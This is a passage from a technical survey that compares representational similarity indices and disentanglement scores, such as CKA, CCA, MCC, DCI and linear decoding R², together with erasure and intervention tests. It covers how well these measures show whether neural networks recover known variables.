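Many of the misleading scores described so far came from layers designed to mislead. To test the indices more generally, several groups chose a property that a good index should detect, collected networks that differ in it, and checked whether the scores tracked those differences. These studies compare networks with one another instead of with a ground-truth matrix, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether a network recovered known variables.

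### Matching layers between networks

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues based much of their case for CKA on the layer-matching test mentioned earlier, in which researchers use an index to match each layer to its counterpart in a network with different random starting weights. They used ten image classifiers with ten layers each and left out the output layer, so random guessing would succeed one time in nine. They also ran the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four points in each of 12 sublayers.

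| Index | Image classifiers | Transformers, range over the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3% to 94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8% to 95.3% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9% to 89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |

On the image classifiers, linear CKA was almost perfect, PWCCA was no better than guessing, and mean CCA was far worse. Layer width probably biased mean CCA towards the wrong layers. The first layers of these classifiers have 16 filters on a 32-by-32 grid, or 16,384 units, and the comparison used 50,000 images. By the formula for chance, p/(n − 1), a layer that wide has a mean squared CCA of about 0.33 with any narrower layer, even if the two are unrelated.

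The Transformer results fit this explanation. The sublayers all have the same width and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the CCA family matched most sublayers correctly. Linear CKA did worse than it had on the image classifiers, and at some points worse than CCA, so its large lead in the first column does not hold in general.

The test assumes that layers in the same position have the most similar representations. That is reasonable for networks that differ only in their starting weights, but passing the test doesn't show what the layers contain. If two classifiers had both lost the same five variables, their layers could still match perfectly. A match can also depend on very few directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two classifiers shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

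An index can do badly on this test for the same reasons that make it suitable for measuring recovery. One step in each Transformer sublayer multiplies every unit by its own learned constant. Linear CKA matched 78.6% of sublayers before this step and 95.6% after it, while mean CCA matched 85.3% both times. Unless a constant is zero, the step doesn't change which variables a linear regression can decode, so a score that measures recovery up to linear mixing should stay the same, as CCA's did.

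### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues treated a similarity index as a kind of statistical test. It should respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). They first ran two simple checks on BERT.

To test specificity, they compared BERT networks pretrained from different random seeds, on the assumption that such networks learn similar representations. PWCCA failed this test, placing layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Linear CKA did better, placing the other network's layer 7 closer than the first network's layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance could distinguish a change of layer from a change of seed only for layers four or five apart.

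This is consistent with PWCCA's good results on the translation Transformers. The layer-matching test only ranks the layers of the other network, so the correct layer can rank closest even when its PWCCA distance is very large.

The sensitivity check addresses recovery more directly. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one after another, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear probe on the remaining components to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layer exceeded the average distance between networks with different seeds.

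| Index | Components deleted before detection | Fall in probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 80% to 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 80% to 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 80% to 63% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected a change. By that point, only about 23 components were left in a BERT layer with 768 units. The exact percentages depend on the threshold for a change, which was the distance between networks trained from different seeds. A smaller threshold would have made every index look more sensitive, but this one is natural for anyone who reads CKA scores as "about as similar as two training runs".

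#### From two checks to a benchmark

To replace these intuitions with measurements, Ding and colleagues devised a general procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or random seed.
2. Measure one ability of each, such as the accuracy of a probe.
3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
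5. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences.

The next table gives the Spearman rank correlations. "Unfamiliar" tests use inputs unlike those in training. PWCCA has no values for the image classifiers because their layers had more units than there were inputs.

| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | probe for whether a text answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
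| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | unfamiliar sentence pairs with overlapping words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | unfamiliar sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | unfamiliar sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
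| Image classifiers: seed and layer | probe for 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image classifiers: seed and layer | probe for house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image classifiers: seed | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA did slightly better than the other indices when the layers varied, but clearly worse when the components varied. Procrustes distance was always close to the best index. All three had some success when the fine-tuning seed varied, which partly overturns the result of the first check. Networks that differed only in this seed ranged from 0% to nearly 60% accuracy on the unfamiliar sentence pairs, so an index insensitive to the seed would have missed a real difference.

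Every index did badly on the rows for antonyms, numbers and corrupted images, so Ding and colleagues call these a challenge set. They suggest that the indices did badly because accuracy varied less in these cases, or because two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one.

Even a high correlation in this benchmark is not evidence about recovery, because the procedure reduces each representation to one accuracy, and two layers can have the same accuracy while containing different information. For example, a layer that has lost the cup's position and one that has lost the knife's could score equally well on a task that can be solved using either position.

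### Recurrent networks that solve the same task

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) comes closest in this group to testing recovery, because its tasks have known variables. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry their activations forward as memory. In one task, the network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and must keep reporting the latest pulse in each stream, so it has to remember three binary variables.

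They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random starts. The networks trained on the memory task reached low error, and each computed its outputs as weighted sums of its units' activity, so they must all have encoded the three variables in a form that a linear decoder can read.

SVCCA nonetheless separated the networks by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave a similar grouping. To examine how the networks stored their memories, the researchers then looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activation that don't change while the input stays the same. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three variables, with unstable ones between them that directed its activity from one memory to another. Graphs of these points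 and the transitions between them were very similar across architectures.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. In networks that generated a wave at a requested frequency, the fixed points again showed no systematic grouping. In networks that summed one of two noisy signals and ignored the other, the fixed points still differed by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. On this last task, SVCCA could also give a higher similarity score to a trained and an untrained network than to two trained networks with different activation functions. The fixed-point comparison only works between networks with the same number of fixed points, so on the memory task the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number.

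The results of Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that scores comparing the networks with the three remembered variables could vary with the architecture, even though every network had recovered the variables, because the architecture affects the geometry in which a network stores them. The study did not compute these scores.

### Benchmarks with many indices

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing to 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use networks whose similarity the researchers tried to control. They check whether an index separates networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, networks that rely on different features, networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation,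 and layers at different depths.

The test with different features is the most relevant here because the researchers planted a known variable. They added a shortcut feature to the training data that indicated the label, and varied how often it was correct. Networks whose shortcuts were equally reliable form a group, and they should be more similar to each other than to the rest. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every pair from the same group is rated more similar than every pair from different groups. The next table shows this test and the one for individual predictions, where the score is a rank correlation. It covers one architecture and dataset for each kind of data. Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between two layers.

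| Index | Predictions: graphs | Predictions: text | Predictions: images | Shortcut: graphs | Shortcut: text | Shortcut: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
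| Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance separated the shortcut groups perfectly for the image and graph networks, but not for BERT, the text network. An index that detects a known feature in one setting can therefore miss a comparable one in another. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no index was best everywhere.

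Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' validation performance to confirm that training had the intended effect. But they acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally, so an index may sometimes score low because the assumed similarity is wrong. The benchmark also covers mainly last hidden layers, but someone looking for designed variables may need to examine an earlier layer.

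#### Agreement with behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, viewed CKA more favourably. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, which included stylised pictures, silhouettes, faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, then compared the models' decisions and mistakes on held-out images. They correlated the resulting table of behavioural similarity between models with the similarity table from each index.

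| Index | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

The first three indices were also the best at separating trained from untrained models. The two kinds of pair differed by an average of 3.73 standard deviations in Procrustes distance, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. The models included randomly initialised versions of four architectures, so this coarse distinction could account for part of the correlation with behaviour. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences, and that a different way of reading behaviour from the activations could change the results.

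Regression can still be used to test for recovery despite the low value for linear predictivity, which measures how well one network's activations predict another network's units. A trained network can predict an untrained network's units well, because those units need not contain anything learned in training. Linear decoding instead uses a network's activations to predict the designed variables. A high R² means that those variables can be linearly decoded from the activations, and controls such as an untrained network show whether training was responsible.

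### The same function with different representations

All these studies assume to some degree that networks doing the same thing should have similar representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how far this assumption can fail in a simple case. Their network is linear and has two weight matrices. W₁ turns an input x into the hidden activations W₁x, and W₂ turns those into the output W₂W₁x.

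Any invertible matrix can mix the hidden activations without changing the output, provided that W₂ undoes the mixing, as in the argument for CCA's invariance. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ ignores them or cancels their effect. Together, these freedoms allow almost any hidden representation. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers but different outputs if their W₂ matrices differ.

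Nonlinear networks can also change their activations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same for the entire training set. Researchers had already retrained image classifiers to produce chosen CKA maps with almost no loss of accuracy, and this analysis helps explain why that is possible.

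#### When similarity does follow function

In two classes of perfect solutions to the linear network, the training data completely determine the hidden layer's similarity matrix, so hidden representations within a class can differ only by rotations and reflections. Solutions in the first class minimize the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared weights in W₂. Those in the second minimize the sum of the squared weights in both matrices.

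Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random through the perfect solutions and tracked the RSA scores between them. The scores stayed constant when each network belonged to one of the two constrained classes. They fluctuated unpredictably when either network came from the less constrained solutions, even if both networks computed the same function. Two networks that computed the same function also got an imperfect score when they came from different constrained classes.

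Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into one of the two classes, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Errors in W₁ are multiplied by W₂ before they reach the output, and errors in W₂ are multiplied by the hidden activations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared weights in W₂ and the squared hidden activations. Networks in the first class minimize this sum.

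Suppose the network's task is to output the ten designed variables of the worked case. W₂ is then a linear decoder, so every perfect solution has a linear decoding R² of 1. The CKA between the hidden layer and Z is also 1 in the solutions most robust to weight noise, because their hidden layers give all ten variables equal variance and contain nothing else. In other perfect solutions, unequal amplitudes and unrelated content can make CKA much lower.

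Now suppose the task needs only the cup's position, although the input also shows the knife. Some perfect solutions keep the knife's position in the hidden layer, while both constrained classes drop it. A network can therefore perform perfectly whether or not it recovers the knife's position. This analysis describes which solutions exist but doesn't show which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour small weights, which would make arbitrary solutions less common in practice than in theory.

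### CKA and CCA as averages over decoders

The benchmark results are mixed, but the indices have a precise relation to decoding. Harvey and colleagues derived it using a decoding target t, which assigns one number to every input. The argument below is for linear CKA with both matrices centred.

1. Choose weights w so that the readout Xw agrees with t, while paying a penalty for large weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀt, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀt.
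2. Do the same for Z. Its readout is proportional to ZZᵀt.
3. Measure the agreement between the two readouts by their dot product, tᵀXXᵀZZᵀt.
4. Average over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The result is ⟨XXᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩, the numerator of CKA.
5. Divide by the sizes of the two similarity matrices, as CKA does.

CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between the readouts from X and from Z. If we penalise the size of the readout instead of the weights, the best readout is ordinary linear regression. The same average is then the mean squared CCA correlation if X and Z have equal widths, and a rescaled version of it if they don't.

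The random targets in step 4 are unlike most real tasks, since they can assign opposite values to two nearly identical scenes. When one matrix is Z, however, the average has a more concrete meaning. The numerator equals

Σᵥ zᵥᵀXXᵀzᵥ

where zᵥ is the column of designed variable v. Each term measures how well the penalised readout of a designed variable agrees with the variable itself. The score thus describes a decoder that has to keep its weights small. Such a decoder can't amplify a faint variable, which is why faint variables barely affect CKA, including ones that the network uses, such as the hard features in the earlier experiments. CCA describes a decoder that can use weights of any size.

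Harvey and colleagues also define best-case and worst-case agreement, which are the agreement between the two readouts on the targets where they agree most and least. These two values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the product of the two similarity matrices. Average agreement can be high even when the worst case is poor. For example, a layer that holds nine of ten equal variables has a CKA of 0.95, but the layer's readout is zero when the target is the tenth variable.

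Procrustes distance limits how much the readouts from two representations can differ. If both matrices have size 1, the squared distance d² runs from 0 to 2, and the average squared difference between readouts is at most (4d² − d⁴)/R, where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two similarity matrices. A d² of 0.1 therefore keeps the average squared difference below 10% of its maximum, 4/R. The difference between readouts limits Procrustes distance less tightly. If the average squared difference is 0.02, d² can be at most 0.2 when R is 2, but it can reach 1 when R is 50, that is, when many small differences separate the representations.

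### Information that a given decoder can use

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) bases similarity on decoders rather than on a similarity index. Usable information is the reduction in prediction error that a specified family of decoders, such as all linear maps, can achieve with a representation. Two representations are similar relative to that family if each can be reconstructed from the other by a decoder in the family. Enlarging the family can raise the similarity but not lower it, so two layers may be different when only rotations are allowed and identical when any linear map is allowed.

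This kind of similarity is provably sufficient for similar performance, but not necessary. If two representations can reconstruct each other perfectly, they support the same predictions on every task that the input determines, provided that combining two decoders from the family gives another decoder in that family. Similarity on a detailed task also carries over to any coarser task derived from it. For example, layers that support the same classification into 100 kinds of object also support the same classification into 20 broader groups of those kinds.

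One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the probability that one layer could replace the other with little loss of accuracy also approached 1. The layers in many pairs with low reconstruction scores could also replace each other.

Almudévar and Ortega then checked how closely the standard indices track how well one layer can be reconstructed from another by rotation and uniform scaling. Across layer pairs, CKA accounted for 94% of the variation in the reconstruction score, RSA for 91% and SVCCA for 65%. The results support treating CKA as a good approximation to this score, at least in the simple fully connected networks used for this comparison. None of the paper's experiments include Transformers or compare different types of architecture.

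The symmetric score is stricter than recovery requires. It takes the worse of the two directions of reconstruction, so it is low whenever one representation contains more than the other. If a layer holds all ten designed variables and the lighting, a decoder can reconstruct Z from the layer but not the layer from Z. Recovery only requires reconstructing Z from the layer, and with linear decoders the score for that direction is the linear decoding R².

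### What a high score guarantees

For independent standardised variables, a high CKA with Z does guarantee something about decoding. The section on high-variance directions gave the inequality CKA ≤ √(Σρᵢ⁴/10) for ten variables, where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations. No ρᵢ exceeds 1, so ρᵢ⁴ is at most ρᵢ². It follows that

average decoding R² ≥ CKA²

A layer that holds five of the ten variables at equal variance reaches this limit, with a CKA of 0.71 and an average R² of 0.5.

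The guarantee also covers targets that are weighted sums of the variables. For example, if two of the variables are the cup's and the knife's positions, their difference is how far the cup is to the right of the knife. The R² for any weighted sum is at least the smallest ρᵢ², which gives the last column of the table.

| Linear CKA with ten variables | Average R² is at least | R² for every weighted sum is at least |
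|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

These values apply to the inputs used to fit the regression. With 512 units and 2,000 inputs, regressing on unrelated activations gives an average R² of about 0.26, so a CKA below about 0.5 does not guarantee a better fit than chance. If the designed variables are correlated or have unequal variances, a CKA of 0.95 no longer provides the guarantee shown here.

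The guarantee covers only linear targets. The distance between the cup and the knife, regardless of which is on the right, is not a weighted sum of their positions, so even with a CKA of 1, a linear decoder would fail to recover it from the activations, just as it fails on Z itself. A nonlinear decoder could compute the distance from either. The guarantee also does not cover the network's own output, because later layers may not use variables that a decoder can read perfectly.

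## What to measure beside the index

CKA gives one score for all ten variables in the worked case, so a high score doesn't show which of them a layer holds. Researchers can find out by scoring each variable separately. Those who study disentanglement (the recovery of separate variables by separate units) mostly do this with linear decoding R², the mean correlation coefficient or DCI. These measures also fail under some conditions, and none of them shows that the network uses a variable, which researchers can only test with an experiment on the activations.

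### Three scores for known variables

In the worked case, held-out linear decoding gives a separate R² for each of the ten variables. If all ten values are 1, the layer has recovered the variables up to linear mixing. Harvey and colleagues, who related CKA to an average over random decoding targets, suggest fixing the target when a comparison tests a specific hypothesis, and here each column of Z is such a target. Cloos and colleagues held out whole experimental conditions, which is stricter than holding out random rows. In the earlier example of two rooms, this would mean fitting the regression in the kitchen and testing it in the garage.

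The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether single units match single variables. The researcher correlates every unit with every variable, ignores the signs, and assigns each variable its own unit so that the total is as large as possible:

MCC = max Σᵥ |corr(x_u(v), zᵥ)| / k

Here u(v) is the unit assigned to variable v, and no two variables share a unit. An MCC of 1 means recovery up to permutation and rescaling. With Spearman instead of Pearson correlation, MCC is also 1 when each unit's activation is an increasing or decreasing function of one variable.

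*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser alternative to one-to-one matching, in which each variable is matched to its best unit even if another variable is matched to the same one. If one unit holds a + b and a second holds noise, the looser version gives 0.71 and the one-to-one version gives 0.35, so a paper should report which it used.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a predictor for each variable and records how important each unit was for each prediction. Let P(u, v) be the share of unit u's total importance that goes to variable v. The unit's disentanglement is

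D(u) = 1 + Σᵥ P(u, v) log P(u, v) / log k

The disentanglement score D(u) of a unit u is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score averages D(u) over units, giving more weight to more important units. Completeness applies the same formula to each variable, using how important each unit is for predicting it, so it is 1 when only one unit helps to predict the variable. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors, and a later extension adds explicitness, which is high when simple predictors are enough.

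The next table gives scores for the three codes from the earlier table of transformations, assuming a and b are independent standard normal variables. DCI uses a flexible predictor.

| Code | Linear R² | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2b, 3a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b, a − b | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0 |
| a³, b³ | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

All three codes preserve a and b completely, so the disagreements reflect the form of the code. Mueller and colleagues explain how to interpret the DCI scores together. Perfect informativeness and explicitness imply recovery up to linear mixing. Perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply that each unit holds some invertible function of one variable. If all four scores are perfect, only the order and signs remain undetermined.

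Giving each variable its own code has practical value even when R² is already high. Zheng and colleagues rotated mixed codes until each one matched a single variable, which left the linear R² unchanged. The rotation improved results on all six tests in which a module could use only a few codes, including image editing and control.

### Four tests on artificial codes

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores by building codes directly from known variables. They trained no encoder, so a wrong score could only come from the measure. Most experiments used five variables and 1,000 samples. The variables were independent, correlated, or partly determined by one another. The codes included scaled copies of the variables, distorted copies, linear mixtures, incomplete sets, several kinds of larger sets, and random numbers.

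In a review of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden variables, MCC was the main measure in 25, R² in nine and DCI in two. Although MCC was the most popular measure, it did worst in the same study's tests.

| What the score should withstand | MCC | DCI disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the variables | fails | partly passes | passes |
| Loss of some variables | fails | partly passes | partly passes |
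| More codes than variables | fails | fails | fails |
| Codes of pure noise | fails | partly passes | passes |

#### Noise

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many units as samples. Some units correlate with a variable by chance, and the matching selects those with the strongest correlations. For p units and n samples, they derive an approximate noise level of √(2 ln p / n).

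The score of 0.83 is hard to reconcile with that formula. Joshi and colleagues list a predicted level of 0.48 for the same ratio, which corresponds to 10 units and 20 inputs. With 20 inputs, the best of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.42. A one-to-one matching can't average more than that, because the 0.42 already assumes that every variable gets its best unit. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that fail in small samples, but this calculation suggests that something else also raised the score.

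The formula also shows that the ratio of units to inputs does not by itself determine the noise level. With 500 units and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is again one half, but the noise level is 0.11. Joshi and colleagues call MCC unreliable once the units exceed a tenth of the inputs. That rule would exclude the worked case of 512 units and 2,000 inputs, where the noise level is only about 0.08. Shuffling the rows of Z and recomputing MCC measures the noise level directly.

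#### Correlated variables

MCC can approach 1 for mixed codes when the variables are correlated. Suppose the two codes are a + εb and εa + b, with ε between 0 and 1, and a and b have a correlation of r. Each code's correlation with its own variable is

(1 + εr) / √(1 + ε² + 2εr)

When codes are mixed to the same degree (ε = 0.5), MCC is 0.89 if the variables are independent, 0.94 if their correlation r is 0.5, and 0.99 if r is 0.9. Mixed codes reached 0.97 in experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

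Correlation between the variables usually inflates MCC, but for some mixtures it makes the score too low. With the codes a + b and a − b, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 as r rises from 0 to 0.9, because the difference between two similar variables correlates weakly with both. DCI disentanglement is also too low for mixed codes, dropping almost to zero even when the mixing is moderate. A researcher with a simulator can avoid the problem by computing both scores on inputs where the variables vary independently.

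#### One surviving variable

When Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten independent variables, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was still 1 because it averaged only over the matched pairs. Dividing by the number of variables instead gives the correct 0.1. This failure can occur only when the representation has fewer dimensions than there are variables. In a 512-unit layer, every variable is matched to a unit, so losing one of ten perfectly matched variables lowers MCC by about a tenth.

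DCI disentanglement provably has the same defect in large samples. No unit helps to predict a lost variable, so that variable has no importance and no weight in the average. The paper describes the corresponding experiment in two ways, as a perfect score with nine of ten variables lost and as a steady decline. The average R² is more informative here because it drops to about 0.1 when only one of ten variables survives.

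#### Wide layers

Extra units can lower MCC when several of them jointly encode a variable. MCC was about 0.85 when each variable was stored as a sine and a cosine. It was about 0.65 when ten units divided up each variable's range, although those units together still determined the variable. Extra units inflated DCI disentanglement instead. For linear mixtures, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per variable to about 0.80 with ten. One likely reason is that among many random mixtures, some happen to weight one variable much more than the others. The worked case has 51 units per variable, so a high disentanglement score there would be weak evidence of separate encoding.

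Of the three, R² has the best record, but the paper is inconsistent about how well it handles wide codes. One summary describes R² as robust to extra codes, while another reports a failure, and R² did collapse in an experiment with nonlinear codes. The paper also describes R² as linear regression in one place and as cross-validated nonlinear regression in another, so the near-zero R² scores on noise probably come more from testing on held-out inputs than from using a linear model.

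### When a missing variable is no loss

A network may be able to omit a variable with a low R² without losing information. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, for example, a layer that encodes only temperature and current loses no information, because these determine the resistance and the voltage. A layer that encodes only temperature and resistance also holds two variables, but it loses the current and the voltage. MCC, averaged over matched pairs, gives both layers a perfect score.

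Linear R² distinguishes the two layers for this circuit, where resistance is a linear function of temperature and voltage is current times resistance. If the current alternates around zero and the resistance has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the first layer has an R² of 1 for temperature, resistance and current, and 0.96 for voltage. The second layer has an R² of 1 for temperature and resistance, and 0 for current and voltage.

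R² can also be low for a layer that contains all the needed information. Suppose the worked case had an eleventh column, the distance between the cup and the knife. A layer with perfect copies of both positions would have a linear R² of 0 for that distance. Joshi and colleagues found that R² and DCI detected a redundant variable when one other variable determined it, as when z₂ = z₁³. No measure detected a variable that depended on two others jointly, even with a nonlinear predictor.

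The simulator's equations are a better guide. Before scoring a network, the researcher can use them to list which variables determine which others. If a variable has a low R² but the variables the layer does hold determine it, the layer has lost no information about it, though a later module may still need it in explicit form. Joshi and colleagues note that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

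### Removing one variable from the activations

A removal test shows whether an index responds to a particular variable. The researcher computes the index, removes the cup's position from the activations, and recomputes the index with Z unchanged.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a standard formula for erasing a variable from activations without iterative training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that after erasure, no linear predictor of the variable can do better than the best constant guess, and that among linear methods that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in squared distance. For a single numerical variable, it removes at most one direction. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the variable, so the researcher should check a nonlinear decoder as well as the linear R² after erasure.

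Three layers from the worked case each hold perfect copies of all ten variables. Erasing one variable lowers that variable's R² from 1 to 0 in every layer, but how much CKA changes depends on the layer.

| Layer | Erased variable | CKA before | CKA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables at equal amplitude | any one | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One variable at a tenth of the others' amplitude | the faint one | 0.950 | 0.949 |
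| One variable at ten times the others' amplitude | the dominant one | 0.34 | 0.95 |

In the second layer, CKA is almost the same with and without the faint variable, so it can't be evidence that the layer holds that variable. In the third layer, losing a variable nearly triples the score. A researcher who used CKA to choose between the two versions of that layer would pick the one with less information.

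Correlated variables complicate the test. If the positions of a cup and its saucer have a correlation of 0.99, erasing the cup's position also removes 98% of the variance in the saucer's position, so the change in the index reflects both losses.

Removing a variable can also test whether the network uses it, if the researcher runs the rest of the network on the edited activations. The *LEACE* paper applies the erasure at every layer in turn, which keeps later layers from using information that survived elsewhere. If performance drops, the network was using something that the erasure removed. Setting the variable to a chosen value is a sharper test, because the simulator can predict the result.

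### Changing the encoded value

Suppose the network controls a robot arm that picks up the cup. The test has five steps:

1. Find a direction in the activations that encodes the cup's position.
2. Choose an input and a new position, such as 10 cm further left.
3. Move the activations along the direction until the readout gives the new position.
4. Run the remaining layers and record where the arm reaches.
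5. Compute where it should reach with the cup in the new position, and compare.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports an intervention test on networks that solve cube puzzles. The experimenters overwrote the encoded state of the cube with a different one and counted a success when the network's next move suited the new state.

Any large disturbance can change an output, so the edit's effect needs to be compared with controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits towards the wrong target. For networks that predict many steps ahead, it also requires the edit to start the intended trajectory, not only change the immediate readout.

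Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report a case in *MetaOthello* where similarity would have poorly predicted the effect of an intervention. They trained networks on move sequences from two variants of the board game Othello and fitted directions for the state of each square. In one pair of variants, the matching directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Yet directions fitted on one variant changed the network's predictions in the other nearly as effectively as that variant's own directions.

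#### When a good decoder gives a useless direction

An edit can fail because its direction is wrong, so a failed edit does not prove that the network does not use the variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many decoders can reach the same accuracy using different directions.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary regression comes to choose a bad one. Along a principal component with variance σ², the regression weight on n inputs is

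w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the variable and λ is the penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0. If σ² is tiny, even a chance covariance then produces a large weight.

Suppose one component has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with the cup's position, and a second contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. With 2,000 inputs, a least-squares decoder gives the first a weight of 0.95 and typically gives the second a weight of about 7, positive or negative. The noise typically changes the predictions by only about 7 × 0.001 = 0.007, but its large weight turns the decoder's direction about 82 degrees away from the first component. An edit along the decoder's direction that shifts the readout by 1 therefore shifts the first component by only 0.02. Setting the ridge penalty λ to 2 cuts the noise weight to 0.007 and leaves the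 other weight almost unchanged.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. They could compute exactly both the correct belief about the state and the correct output for any belief. The third method in the table, distributed alignment search, finds a direction by training on the results of edits.

| Method | Decoding error | Error after edits |
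|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Edits with the best decoder, ordinary regression, had almost no effect on the output. Testing on held-out inputs did not reveal this problem, because ordinary regression's decoding error was still less than a tenth of ridge regression's. In the language model Llama-2-7B, where the variable was a person's year of birth, testing on held-out inputs did reveal the problem with ordinary regression. Edits with it left the error at 13.7, the same as no edit, while edits with ridge regression reduced it to 7.1.

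Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose edits work best. They chose the penalty and measured its success on the same data, so a recovery study should reserve fresh inputs for the final test. Ridge regression is also not guaranteed to find the direction the network uses. The weakly penalised decoder remains the better test of whether the variable is present, and a study can report both decoders.

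#### Used but hard to decode, decodable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took vision transformers that count objects, copied activations from one image to another, and observed the effect on the answer. In middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions strongly affected the answer, although a linear decoder could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a decoder read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but replacing them had no effect on the answer.

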